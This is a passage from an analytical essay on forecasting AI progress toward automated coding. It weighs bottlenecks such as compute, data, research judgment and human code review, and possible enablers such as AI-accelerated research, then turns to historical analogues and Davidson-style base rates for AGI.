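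Developers also need chips to run their models, and Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Efficiency gains can partly make up for a shortage of chips. In one year, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while the underlying compute grew only 2.6-fold.

The 2024 study estimated that, if the trend at the time continued, training would use up the text on the public web by around 2029. Images, video and AI-generated data could take its place. AI-generated data works unusually well for programming, because developers can have a model write many programs, test them automatically and train on the ones that work. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, think that training on self-generated data may overcome the shortage fairly smoothly. *Slowdown After 2028* expresses more doubt, citing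 signs that current reasoning training mostly draws out abilities that the underlying model already has.

Latency is the time a computation spends waiting for earlier steps to finish and for signals to travel between chips. It is the closest of the four to a hard limit, although better network designs could raise the cap. Even the lowest estimate of the cap is 15 times the size of the on-trend run in 2030. Training runs would take about two more years to reach that size, so latency fails the first test for any target before about 2032.

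The strongest argument for a slowdown combines several of these inputs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that larger data centers tend to take longer to build. xAI built its 300-megawatt Colossus cluster in 122 days, but Meta's planned Hyperion cluster, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly starting sometime between 2027 and 2029. If AI still lacks crucial abilities by then, it might take decades to acquire them.

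A slowdown in one input doesn't stop the others. Genewein and colleagues estimate that cheaper hardware multiplies effective compute by 1.5 each year, larger investment by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3, for a combined factor of about 11. If investment stopped growing, that factor would fall to 4.5, and effective compute would take 1.6 times as long to double.

Suppose this happened at the start of 2028 and growth in time horizons, which had been doubling every 3.6 months, slowed by the same factor. The 80% horizon would then reach 2,000 hours, the level Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need, in about October 2029 instead of early 2029. Algorithms might also improve more slowly, because researchers would have less compute for experiments than they expected. If the contribution from algorithms fell from 3 to 2, the date would be mid-2030. So even a fairly severe compute shortage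 would delay the forecast date by months or a year or two, unless progress depends on compute more than I have assumed here.

### Judgment

METR's time horizons come from tasks that a program can check. For its November 2026 update, METR also tested work that needs human judgment. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

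*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found a similar gap in judging research. It measured how often models preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers in 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from that. The test also counts agreement with the researchers as correct, although some of the proposals they preferred might have failed.

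A forecaster needs to know how fast AI's judgment is improving on tasks that are hard to check, and scores from a single date can't show that. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026), Todd argues that people confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. Todd puts AI only a couple of years behind on these tasks, but concedes that research taste and conceptual reasoning may be improving more slowly than average. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives some reason for caution, because the acceleration it documents is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

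A forecast can depend heavily on how fast research judgment improves. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model of AI research to separate two kinds of judgment. The first is knowing which small experiments will also work at large scale, which researchers can test fairly quickly. The second is knowing whether a better score reflects anything of real value. If both improve at the same rate, the model predicts AI that outperforms top human experts in June 2027. If the second improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029. The slower rate is an assumption, so the model shows how sensitive the date is to that rate, not which date is right.

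Poor research judgment may delay the Automated Coder less than it delays any acceleration of AI research, because an AI could do most of a software engineer's work without being able to choose a research direction. Even in research, it isn't clear that judgment is slowing progress yet. According to Mowshowitz's summary of METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

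### Human review

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of coding agents that Ars Technica reported in October 2026, gives the clearest measurement of a bottleneck in programming. It uses records of 300 million events, such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings, from 718 firms. It compares firms that adopted AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all, and assumes that both groups would have followed similar trends without the tools.

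Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more batches of changes for review. The number of tasks completed and put into use didn't rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase above 12%. There was also no sign that the tasks had become larger. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for revision.

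The agents may still have raised output slightly. If writing code is 30% of the work, Amdahl's law predicts that writing it 30% faster will raise output by only about 7%, which is within the range the study allows. The records therefore can't distinguish a small gain from none. They are better evidence that reviewing has become harder, because Chen and Stratton measured that directly. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a November update that extends the data to August 2026 and still supports the view that developers can't read code as fast as AI produces it.

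*Agentic Code Review* explains that review used to keep up with new code without much planning because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. The obvious fix is to have AI review code as well as write it. In November 2026 Newman and colleagues published a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, which Pipeline Mag covers in *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026). Developers said that AI made their reviews faster and better, but those who used it had as much trouble keeping up as those who didn't. The survey can't show that AI review fails to help, because the teams with the worst backlogs may have been the most eager to try it.

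Spending more on code review relieves the bottleneck only slowly, because experienced reviewers take years to train. But companies can also decide to read less of the code, which is easiest where automatic tests can catch most mistakes. For example, engineers who translate an existing program into another language can compare the two versions. Genewein and colleagues mention one such project, in which an engineer used AI to convert about 500,000 lines of code in under two weeks. Review is therefore a bottleneck only while companies require people to read the code, and they have better reasons to require it for banking software than for a video game.

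METR's trend also excludes human review, because METR's tasks involve no reviewer. A forecaster therefore needs to allow for review when using time horizons to predict the amount of software that companies will finish, but not when using them to predict what AI can do.

### Limits on deployment and limits on capability

A government can also restrict the use of an AI without changing what it can do. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare recounts the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

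The effect of such a restriction on a forecast depends on the target. It directly affects a forecast of how many companies will use AI for most of their programming. It needn't delay an Automated Coder inside an AI company, as long as the company can still use its own models. But a long restriction could delay the resolution of a question based on METR's published time horizons, because METR mostly tests public models.

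Rules that limit training or data center construction would also affect capability. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, alongside a loss of investor confidence and shortages of chips or energy. More spending would do little to overcome a legal ban, and past trends include few examples for estimating the effect of regulation. Forecasts that assume AI will develop as fast as is technically feasible omit this risk.

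### Do forecasters name bottlenecks too readily?

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that forecasters keep mistaking the limits of current AI for lasting ones. In 2013 the researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers' abilities ultimately depended on whether a programmer could write rules for every contingency. Neural networks, which learn from examples, soon got around that limit. Economists then began to describe AI as a cheap way to make predictions, shortly before language models started producing essays and programs. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng's table of what AI could and couldn't do left out programming, mathematics and reading comprehension.

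Erdil sees the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu assumes that language models might affect 20% of work, measured by wages, and that automating 23% of that would be worth the cost, which comes to 4.6% of all work. Erdil considers this reasonable for a somewhat better version of existing AI, but expects AI to become able to do many tasks it couldn't do at all in 2024. Acemoglu's forecast runs to 2034, so it is too early to tell whether it is wrong.

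This kind of error is likely because forecasters can see an obstacle before anyone has invented a way around it. People also have a reason to end a shortage, especially when they are spending billions of dollars on everything else.

But shortages of advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to fast memory, did limit the output of AI chips in 2023 and 2024 despite strong demand, according to Epoch AI. Human review is now limiting software companies, including some of the most advanced users of AI. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports that Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Anthropic's coding tool, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slowed the team down any more, but that verification, review and security now did.

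Erdil's examples mostly concern things that AI supposedly couldn't do, whereas packaging and review concern equipment that takes time to build and work that people still do themselves. These cases are few and were chosen to make a point, so they support only a loose rule. A forecaster should put a wide range of dates on a claim that AI can't do some task, since a new training method could overturn it within a year. The forecaster should give more weight to a five-year wait for a grid connection, but should still check whether developers can build their own power plants.

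## Enablers: what could speed the trend up

An enabler is a change that would make progress faster than the past trend implies, unlike a driver, which the trend already includes. For example, Genewein and colleagues report that investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. Continued growth at that rate is a driver, so only faster growth would count as an enabler.

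If investment started growing fourfold a year, the trend would speed up only modestly. Effective compute would grow 18-fold a year instead of about 11-fold, which is 1.2 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. If growth in time horizons sped up in proportion, a doubling time of 3.6 months would fall to 3 months.

Some enablers increase an input, such as money or chips. Others are better methods, such as a new way of training models. Forecasters argue most about a third kind, feedback, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

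### More money and more chips

AI companies spend much of their revenue on compute, so faster revenue growth could speed up AI progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the combined revenue of the leading companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in 2026.

Much of this acceleration comes from faster-growing companies making up a larger share of the total. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company starts with $10 billion in revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Whether the total keeps growing that fast then depends on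 whether the second company can keep up its growth.

The supply of AI chips has been growing only about 2.5-fold a year, so some of the extra revenue will go toward higher chip prices rather than more chips. Over the next year or two, money is probably a weaker enabler than the revenue figures suggest.

### Reasoning models as a test case

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024.

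According to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, time horizons used to double every seven months but have doubled about every 3.5 months in more recent models. Progress on Epoch AI's capabilities index also roughly doubled in speed in early 2024. The essay suggests reinforcement learning is the likely cause. The timing fits only loosely, because the index sped up some months before o1 came out, though a change in slope is hard to date precisely.

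Over two years, a doubling time of 3.5 months gives about 6.9 doublings, compared with 3.4 at the older pace of seven months. Someone who extended the older trend from the start of 2024 would have predicted time horizons about 11 times too short for the start of 2026.

A forecaster in 2023 could have listed "reinforcement learning for language models" as a possible enabler, but would have had little basis for saying when it would start to work or how much it would help. The relevant results were already public. DeepMind had used reinforcement learning to beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and by 2022 researchers knew that language models did better at mathematics when they wrote out their steps. Even after the trend changed, the change took a long time to confirm. METR raised the possibility of a faster trend in March 2025, when it had only six data points, and had much better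 evidence by January 2026.

A forecaster can allow for a new method without naming it. If they see a 20% chance that an unforeseen technique will double the pace within three years, they can include that in the forecast, as long as they also allow for unforeseen slowdowns. The essay mentions continual learning (the ability to keep learning on the job) and better tools for AI agents as two candidates.

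It is also hard to tell when an enabler will run out. Reinforcement learning could grow quickly at first because it used such a small share of training compute. A method that uses 1% of the compute can grow 50-fold by taking half of it, but only once. The essay therefore predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown so far.

One commenter on the essay thought the slowdown had already begun in the 80% time horizons, which seemed to have jumped and then returned to their earlier slope. If a new method causes a one-time jump that makes time horizons ten times longer, every later milestone arrives about 12 months sooner at 3.6 months per doubling. If it instead halves the doubling time permanently, the time saved is greater for later milestones. Either way, a trend that starts in 2024 already includes the effect of reinforcement learning,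 so a forecaster who uses such a trend shouldn't add that effect again.

### How feedback changes the growth rate

Suppose research accounts for a share *w* of AI progress, and growing compute for the rest. If research becomes *r* times as fast and compute keeps growing as before, progress speeds up by a factor of

(1 − *w*) + *w r*.

If research accounts for half of progress and doubles in speed, overall progress becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 times as fast, and a 3.6-month doubling time shortens to 2.4 months. The 80% time horizon would then reach Kokotajlo's threshold of 2,000 hours in spring 2028 instead of early 2029.

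Half is a reasonable estimate of algorithms' share of the growth in effective compute. If better algorithms multiply effective compute by 3 each year and everything else multiplies it by 3.75, algorithms account for 45% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Genewein and colleagues also cite a higher estimate of sixfold a year for algorithms, which would raise the share to 58%.

The speedup described so far happens only once. Progress keeps accelerating if each improvement in AI speeds up research more than it makes the next improvement harder. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability makes research 30% faster, while the next doubling takes 20% more work. Each doubling then takes 92% as long as the one before (1.2/1.3), so after six doublings the doubling time falls from 3.6 months to 2.2. If research instead gets 20% faster and the work grows by 30%, the doubling time rises to 5.8 months over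 the same six doublings.

Improvements get harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by hiring more people and buying more compute. Cotra points out that faster progress uses up the easy improvements faster, so the speed-up fades unless AI's help keeps growing.

OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) mentions two other things that could slow the loop. Experiments need compute, and as AI takes over more tasks, the ones it handles worst will take up a growing share of researchers' time. Genewein and colleagues think frictions usually slow this kind of growth long before it becomes explosive, but they don't know when that would happen in AI research.

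Companies can also slow the loop deliberately, though a partial restriction may have little effect. After OpenAI tightened security for its Astra model in August, compute for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers offset about 85% of the drop by moving work to other models.

### From faster coding to faster AI

In the formula above, the speed of research means how quickly better algorithms arrive, not how quickly people write code. Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, affects only part of a researcher's work. By Amdahl's law, if coding takes 40% of researchers' time, a fivefold coding uplift makes them only 1.47 times as productive.

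Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra models this with a Cobb–Douglas function, a formula economists use for combining inputs, and gives labour and compute equal weight:

algorithmic progress = √(labour × compute).

If compute stays the same, labour has to become four times as productive to double algorithmic progress. The table shows each step from faster coding to faster overall progress, assuming that coding takes 40% of researchers' time and that algorithms account for half of overall progress.

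| What AI speeds up | Research labour | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 2 times | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 3.4 months |
| Coding, 5 times | 1.47 | 1.21 | 1.11 | 3.3 months |
| Coding, instantly | 1.67 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 3.1 months |
| All research work, 10 times | 10 | 3.16 | 2.08 | 1.7 months |

Even if AI made coding instant, progress would be only about 15% faster. To double the pace, AI would also have to speed up most of the other work, such as designing experiments, running them and interpreting the results.

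Cotra ran a similar calculation backwards, starting from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. For that to happen, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, which would require researchers to be four to nine times as productive. Because improvements get harder to find, Cotra guesses that the productivity figure is now about ten. This means doing everything ten times faster, which would help much more than having ten times as many staff, because people in a large team get in each other's way.

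Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The agreement only weakly supports the calculation, though, because the result depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour has to be about 4 times as productive if its weight is 0.7, 6 times with equal weights, and 21 times if its weight is 0.3.

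### Measuring the speed-up

The strongest way to measure coding uplift is a controlled trial that randomly selects which tasks a developer does with AI. METR ran one with experienced open-source developers and found that early-2025 models slowed them down. In a follow-up, the raw results showed developers working 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

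One reason is that some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to work without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI would cut five of them to five hours each and the others to nine. Over all ten tasks, the developer works 1.43 times as fast with AI. If the developer withholds the first five, the study would show the developer working only 1.11 times as fast.

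The other reason is that developers now run several AI agents at once. If three agents each spend four hours on a task that would take four hours by hand, the time per task hasn't changed, but the developer gets three times as much done.

Surveys give much higher numbers. The average answer in Anthropic's April 2026 staff survey was a fourfold speed-up. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and judged that the survey in that report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size, framing and question granularity, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

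Even an accurate estimate of how long work would have taken without AI can exaggerate the benefit. Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a feature and a set of charts in one eight-hour day. By hand, the feature would have taken eight hours and the charts 24, which looks like a fourfold speed-up. But if the engineer would never have spent more than two hours on the charts, AI has saved only two hours, and the speed-up is closer to 1.25 times.

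The same problem affects measurements of output. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of contributors' active days included more than 24 hours of work by this measure. The share had been 2% a year earlier (only two days out of 101). It then stayed at or below 1% for the rest of 2025, so most of the increase came in 2026.

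Nobody can do more than 24 hours of unaided work in a day, so the rise is consistent with growing uplift. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something else. The estimates also varied, with the highest of the three 2.5 times the lowest for the typical change.

A company can instead measure how often AI finishes the tasks people give it. OpenAI published new figures like this on 18 November in another report, *Research acceleration* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

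OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the same period, which could account for part of the rise. Suppose agents succeed on 80% of one kind of task and 10% of another. If the first kind grows from 20% to 50% of the tasks researchers give them, the overall success rate rises from 24% to 45% without any improvement in the agents. The agents almost certainly did improve, but the figures don't show how much.

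An average success rate can also hide the weakness that holds research back. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the same agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). A success rate doesn't measure time saved either, since someone may have to check the results and redo the failures.

OpenAI also asked 101 people what share of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40%. If output is proportional to headcount, 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, so the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question resembles the one that defines an Automated Coder.

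According to Anthropic's index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. If Claude did that 26% instantly and the rest of the work took as long as before, research labour would be only 1.35 times as productive. For the staff's 12-fold figure to be right, the work that people still lead would also have to go many times faster with AI's help.

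### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 study comes closest to measuring the effect on AI progress itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Much of the earlier period already included reasoning models, so this speed-up is largely in addition to the one they produced.

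Part of the case depends on models Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz notes that with only the public models, someone could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. Including the internal models makes that argument harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The result depends on the method. Other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The index covers well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

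METR can say even less about the cause, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But there was no comparison group, and because METR's report is redacted, outsiders have to take the 80% largely on trust. If it is right, AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72.

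This uncertainty matters when a forecast's target is a speed-up. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, and in August the company said publicly that it had not reached that level. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the company's report put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. With measurements this rough, the answer to a question that resolves at exactly 2 would depend mostly on who did the analysis.

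### Did forecasters see the feedback coming?

People have discussed self-improving AI for decades. Genewein and colleagues trace the idea that it could produce ever-faster growth to Ray Solomonoff in 1985. But forecasters seem to have expected this enabler to take effect later than it did.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, admit that even the most aggressive of their August forecasts gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup factor of 1.7 or more by November. When time horizons were about a working week, *METR Time Horizons* guessed that AI would make companies' research about twice as fast once horizons reached about six months, perhaps in early 2028.

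These forecasts may turn out to be more accurate than they now seem. METR said it would not be surprised if progress at Anthropic were only 1.3 times as fast as before. If that is the case and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is a factor of 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range.

The remaining difficulty for the programming forecast is estimating how much of this feedback the trend already includes. METR's 3.6-month doubling time is based on models that companies built with growing help from AI. Suppose that this help made progress 1.3 times as fast on average over the period and makes it 1.7 times as fast now. The current doubling time would then be 3.6 × 1.3/1.7, or about 2.8 months, rather than the 2.1 months we would get by dividing 3.6 by the full 1.7.

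## Historical analogues and base rates

In the 1950s, compilers (programs that translate human-readable instructions into machine code) took over much of the work that programmers had done by hand. The number of programmers then grew for decades. A forecaster who cites this as evidence about AI is using a historical analogue, which is a single past case. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to be counted together, and a base rate is the share of them in which some outcome occurred. If 5 of 20 earlier efforts to automate a skilled job succeeded within ten years, the base rate is 25%.

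A single case can reveal a mechanism that a forecaster would otherwise miss. For example, compilers made programming cheaper, so people wanted more programs. But one case gives almost no idea of how often the same thing happens, and people may remember it only because it was striking.

### The inside view and the outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team writing a school curriculum and textbook on decision making. Collins recounts in *The outside view* that when Kahneman asked everyone to write down how long a draft of the textbook would take, the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. The project took eight years. After collecting the estimates, Kahneman asked a curriculum expert on the team how similar teams had fared. According to Hayward (2013) in *Major projects*, the expert replied that about 40% had eventually given up and the rest had taken seven to ten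 years. The expert also thought this team was slightly below average, but had already given an estimate similar to everyone else's.

Kahneman and Dan Lovallo use the story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) to illustrate two ways of forecasting. A forecaster taking the inside view works from the plan and the details of the case, while one taking the outside view starts from the record of similar cases. People tend to treat their problem as unique, so they neglect that record even when they know it.

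Forecasters can take the outside view and still use the details of the case. Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 that they start from the average of the class and move towards their own estimate only as far as such estimates have proved accurate. Suppose the finished projects took 8.5 years on average, the team's estimate is 2 years, and past estimates had a correlation of 0.3 with the actual times. The corrected estimate is 8.5 + 0.3 × (2 − 8.5), or about 6.6 years, and there is still a 40% chance that the team never finishes.

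Planners turned this idea into a procedure known as reference class forecasting:

1. Choose a class of past projects that is broad enough to give useful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Place the new project in the distribution, adjusting only for differences with good evidence behind them.

*From Nobel Prize to project management* describes the first use of reference class forecasting in project management, for a tram line in Edinburgh. Suppose planners expect a line to cost £200 million, and half of comparable lines overran their budgets by at least 40% and a fifth by at least 60%. A budget of £280 million then has a 50% chance of being enough, and £320 million has an 80% chance. The method suits railways because cities have finished many of them, but forecasters have no similar list of finished Automated Coders.

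### Structured analogies

When there are too few cases for statistics, a forecaster can at least use analogues systematically. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a procedure for this:

1. An administrator describes the situation to experts.
2. Each expert lists similar past cases, rates how similar they are and records how each turned out.
3. The administrator derives a forecast from these answers, for example by adopting the outcome of the most similar case.

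The last step matters because experts who make the final forecast themselves can ignore an analogue they dislike.

Green and Armstrong asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Experts who used unaided judgment were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, while those who used structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogues and had direct experience of the closest one. But these experts might have done better with any method, so the 60% may overstate how much structured analogies help.

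A later test provides weaker evidence. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014), experts forecast the results of two government programmes, a laptop subsidy for students and internet safety training for parents. Twenty used unaided judgment, and another twenty used a simplified version of structured analogies in which they made the final forecasts themselves. The average percentage error was 8.4% lower with analogies, but it was higher on two of the five questions. Without the question about how many weeks it would take half of the eligible students to join the laptop scheme, the average error would have been about 11% higher with analogies.

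Experts in the second group recalled only about one analogue each. Five others, who met and shared their analogues, had an average error 54% lower than unaided judgment. But they were a single group, all with high expertise, and Green and Armstrong had found that collaboration didn't help. Still, people from different fields are likely to know different cases. Sarma and colleagues want historians of technology, among others, to take part in AI forecasting because it relies on a narrow set of disciplines.

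### What an analogue is evidence about

Electrification is perhaps the most common analogue for AI. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories. Their share reached about half around 1920, and factory productivity surged in the decade that followed. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factory owners at first replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners arrange the factory around the flow of work. Owners often waited to make this change until an old building was due for replacement.

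The history of electrification gives a reason to expect a long delay between when AI can do a software engineer's work and when the economy has reorganized around it. The firms whose coding agents produced more code without more finished software may be at the same stage as a factory that had installed an electric motor but kept its old belts. But that history has little bearing on when AI will be able to do the work, because the slow part was rebuilding factories around motors that already worked.

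The uptake of chatbots suggests a shorter delay. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users about two months after its release in November 2022. About 40% of US adults surveyed in August 2024 had used generative AI, which spread much faster than the personal computer or the early internet. Users needed no new equipment, whereas a factory owner had to buy motors and often a building.

Consumer uptake is a poor guide to changes in companies, though, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month counts as a user. The same survey implied that generative AI was assisting with only about 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Companies can buy subscriptions quickly, but it can take them much longer to decide who is responsible for code that no person has read.

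Chess also offers evidence on how long programmers might stay useful after a machine overtakes them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2005, two amateurs running chess programs on ordinary computers won an online tournament open to grandmasters and to programs playing alone. People could therefore still add something eight years after Deep Blue's win, although they now add almost nothing to the best programs. An Automated Coder might similarly leave engineers with useful work for a while. The length of that period in chess is weak evidence for programming, because chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and programming tools are improving much faster than chess programs did.

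### Sudden jumps in past technologies

A forecaster who extends a trend also needs to estimate how often progress departs sharply from trends. AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of AI researchers, searched history for discontinuities, meaning sudden jumps far above an earlier trend. It collected suggestions of possible discontinuities, then examined nearly 40 trends in which they might appear. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record had been improving by 2% a year and one invention improved it eightfold, the jump counted as about 105 years of progress.

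By 2020, the group had found ten events that clearly produced a jump in at least one trend equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. They included the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons. About a third of the trends contained such a jump, but this is at best an upper bound for technology in general, because people had suggested many of the cases for seeming discontinuous. There was about one large jump per thousand years of trend, but this rate is too low as a general estimate because some of the trends go back to periods when little changed.

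Neither rate transfers easily to AI. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, an eightfold jump equals only 11 months of progress, and a jump of a century would require 333 doublings at once. A sudden eightfold improvement could matter a great deal for programming and still fall far short of a century's progress. A forecaster who wants a base rate for AI should count jumps by their size, such as tenfold improvements, instead of by the years of progress they replaced.

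Whether an invention looks like a sudden jump can depend on the measure chosen. Nuclear weapons delivered about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in explosive power per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, although the cost data were poor. Critics reply that someone who can choose the measure and the period can make almost any invention look gradual. They think physics was a better guide than the trend in past explosives, because scientists could have used measurements of atomic masses to estimate roughly how much energy fission would release.

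People who defend the use of historical patterns agree that the atomic bomb was a sudden change, but they regard it as an explainable exception. The first version of a new device is usually almost useless, but nuclear fuel was so scarce and expensive that the Manhattan Project had strong reasons to solve the practical problems before building anything. The laser also had an enormous physical advantage over earlier light sources, but a crude one was cheap to build, so its inventors could start with a version that had little practical use. AI development has so far been closer to that of the laser, because companies have released many flawed models before better ones. That could change if training runs became so expensive that companies could afford very few.

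### A base rate for something that has never happened

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. No one has built such a system, so a simple count of past successes would give a probability of zero. Davidson starts instead from a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so after *s* successes in *N* trials, the chance of success on the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*N* + 2).

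AI research began as a field in 1956, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. But the rule also implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the field's first year and a 91% chance in its first ten, which is absurdly high for such an ambitious project.

Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a lower first-trial probability *p*, chosen from reference classes. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

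1 / (1/*p* + *n*).

With *p* = 1/300 and *n* = 70, as in 2026, this is 1/370, or 0.27%. The chance of failing that year is 369/370. If AI fails, *n* rises by one, so the chance of failing the next year is 370/371. The product of ten of these fractions is 369/379, because everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of success within ten years is therefore 10/379, or about 2.6%.

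The table shows the results of the same formula for several of Davidson's values of *p* and two start dates for serious research. The later date, 2000, is roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable.

| Basis for the first-trial probability | *p* | AGI within ten years of 2026, counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of scientific fields, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 7.8% | 11.8% |
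| Solving of notable mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| Ambitious goals of scientific fields, conservative reading | 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Low end of Davidson's preferred range | 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The choice of *p* matters much more than the start date. Davidson considers the goals of scientific fields the most relevant class, but the optimistic and conservative readings of that class give values of *p* that differ by a factor of six. The 11 past achievements in this class took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out fields that never reached their goals. The data on mathematical conjectures are better, but Davidson doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

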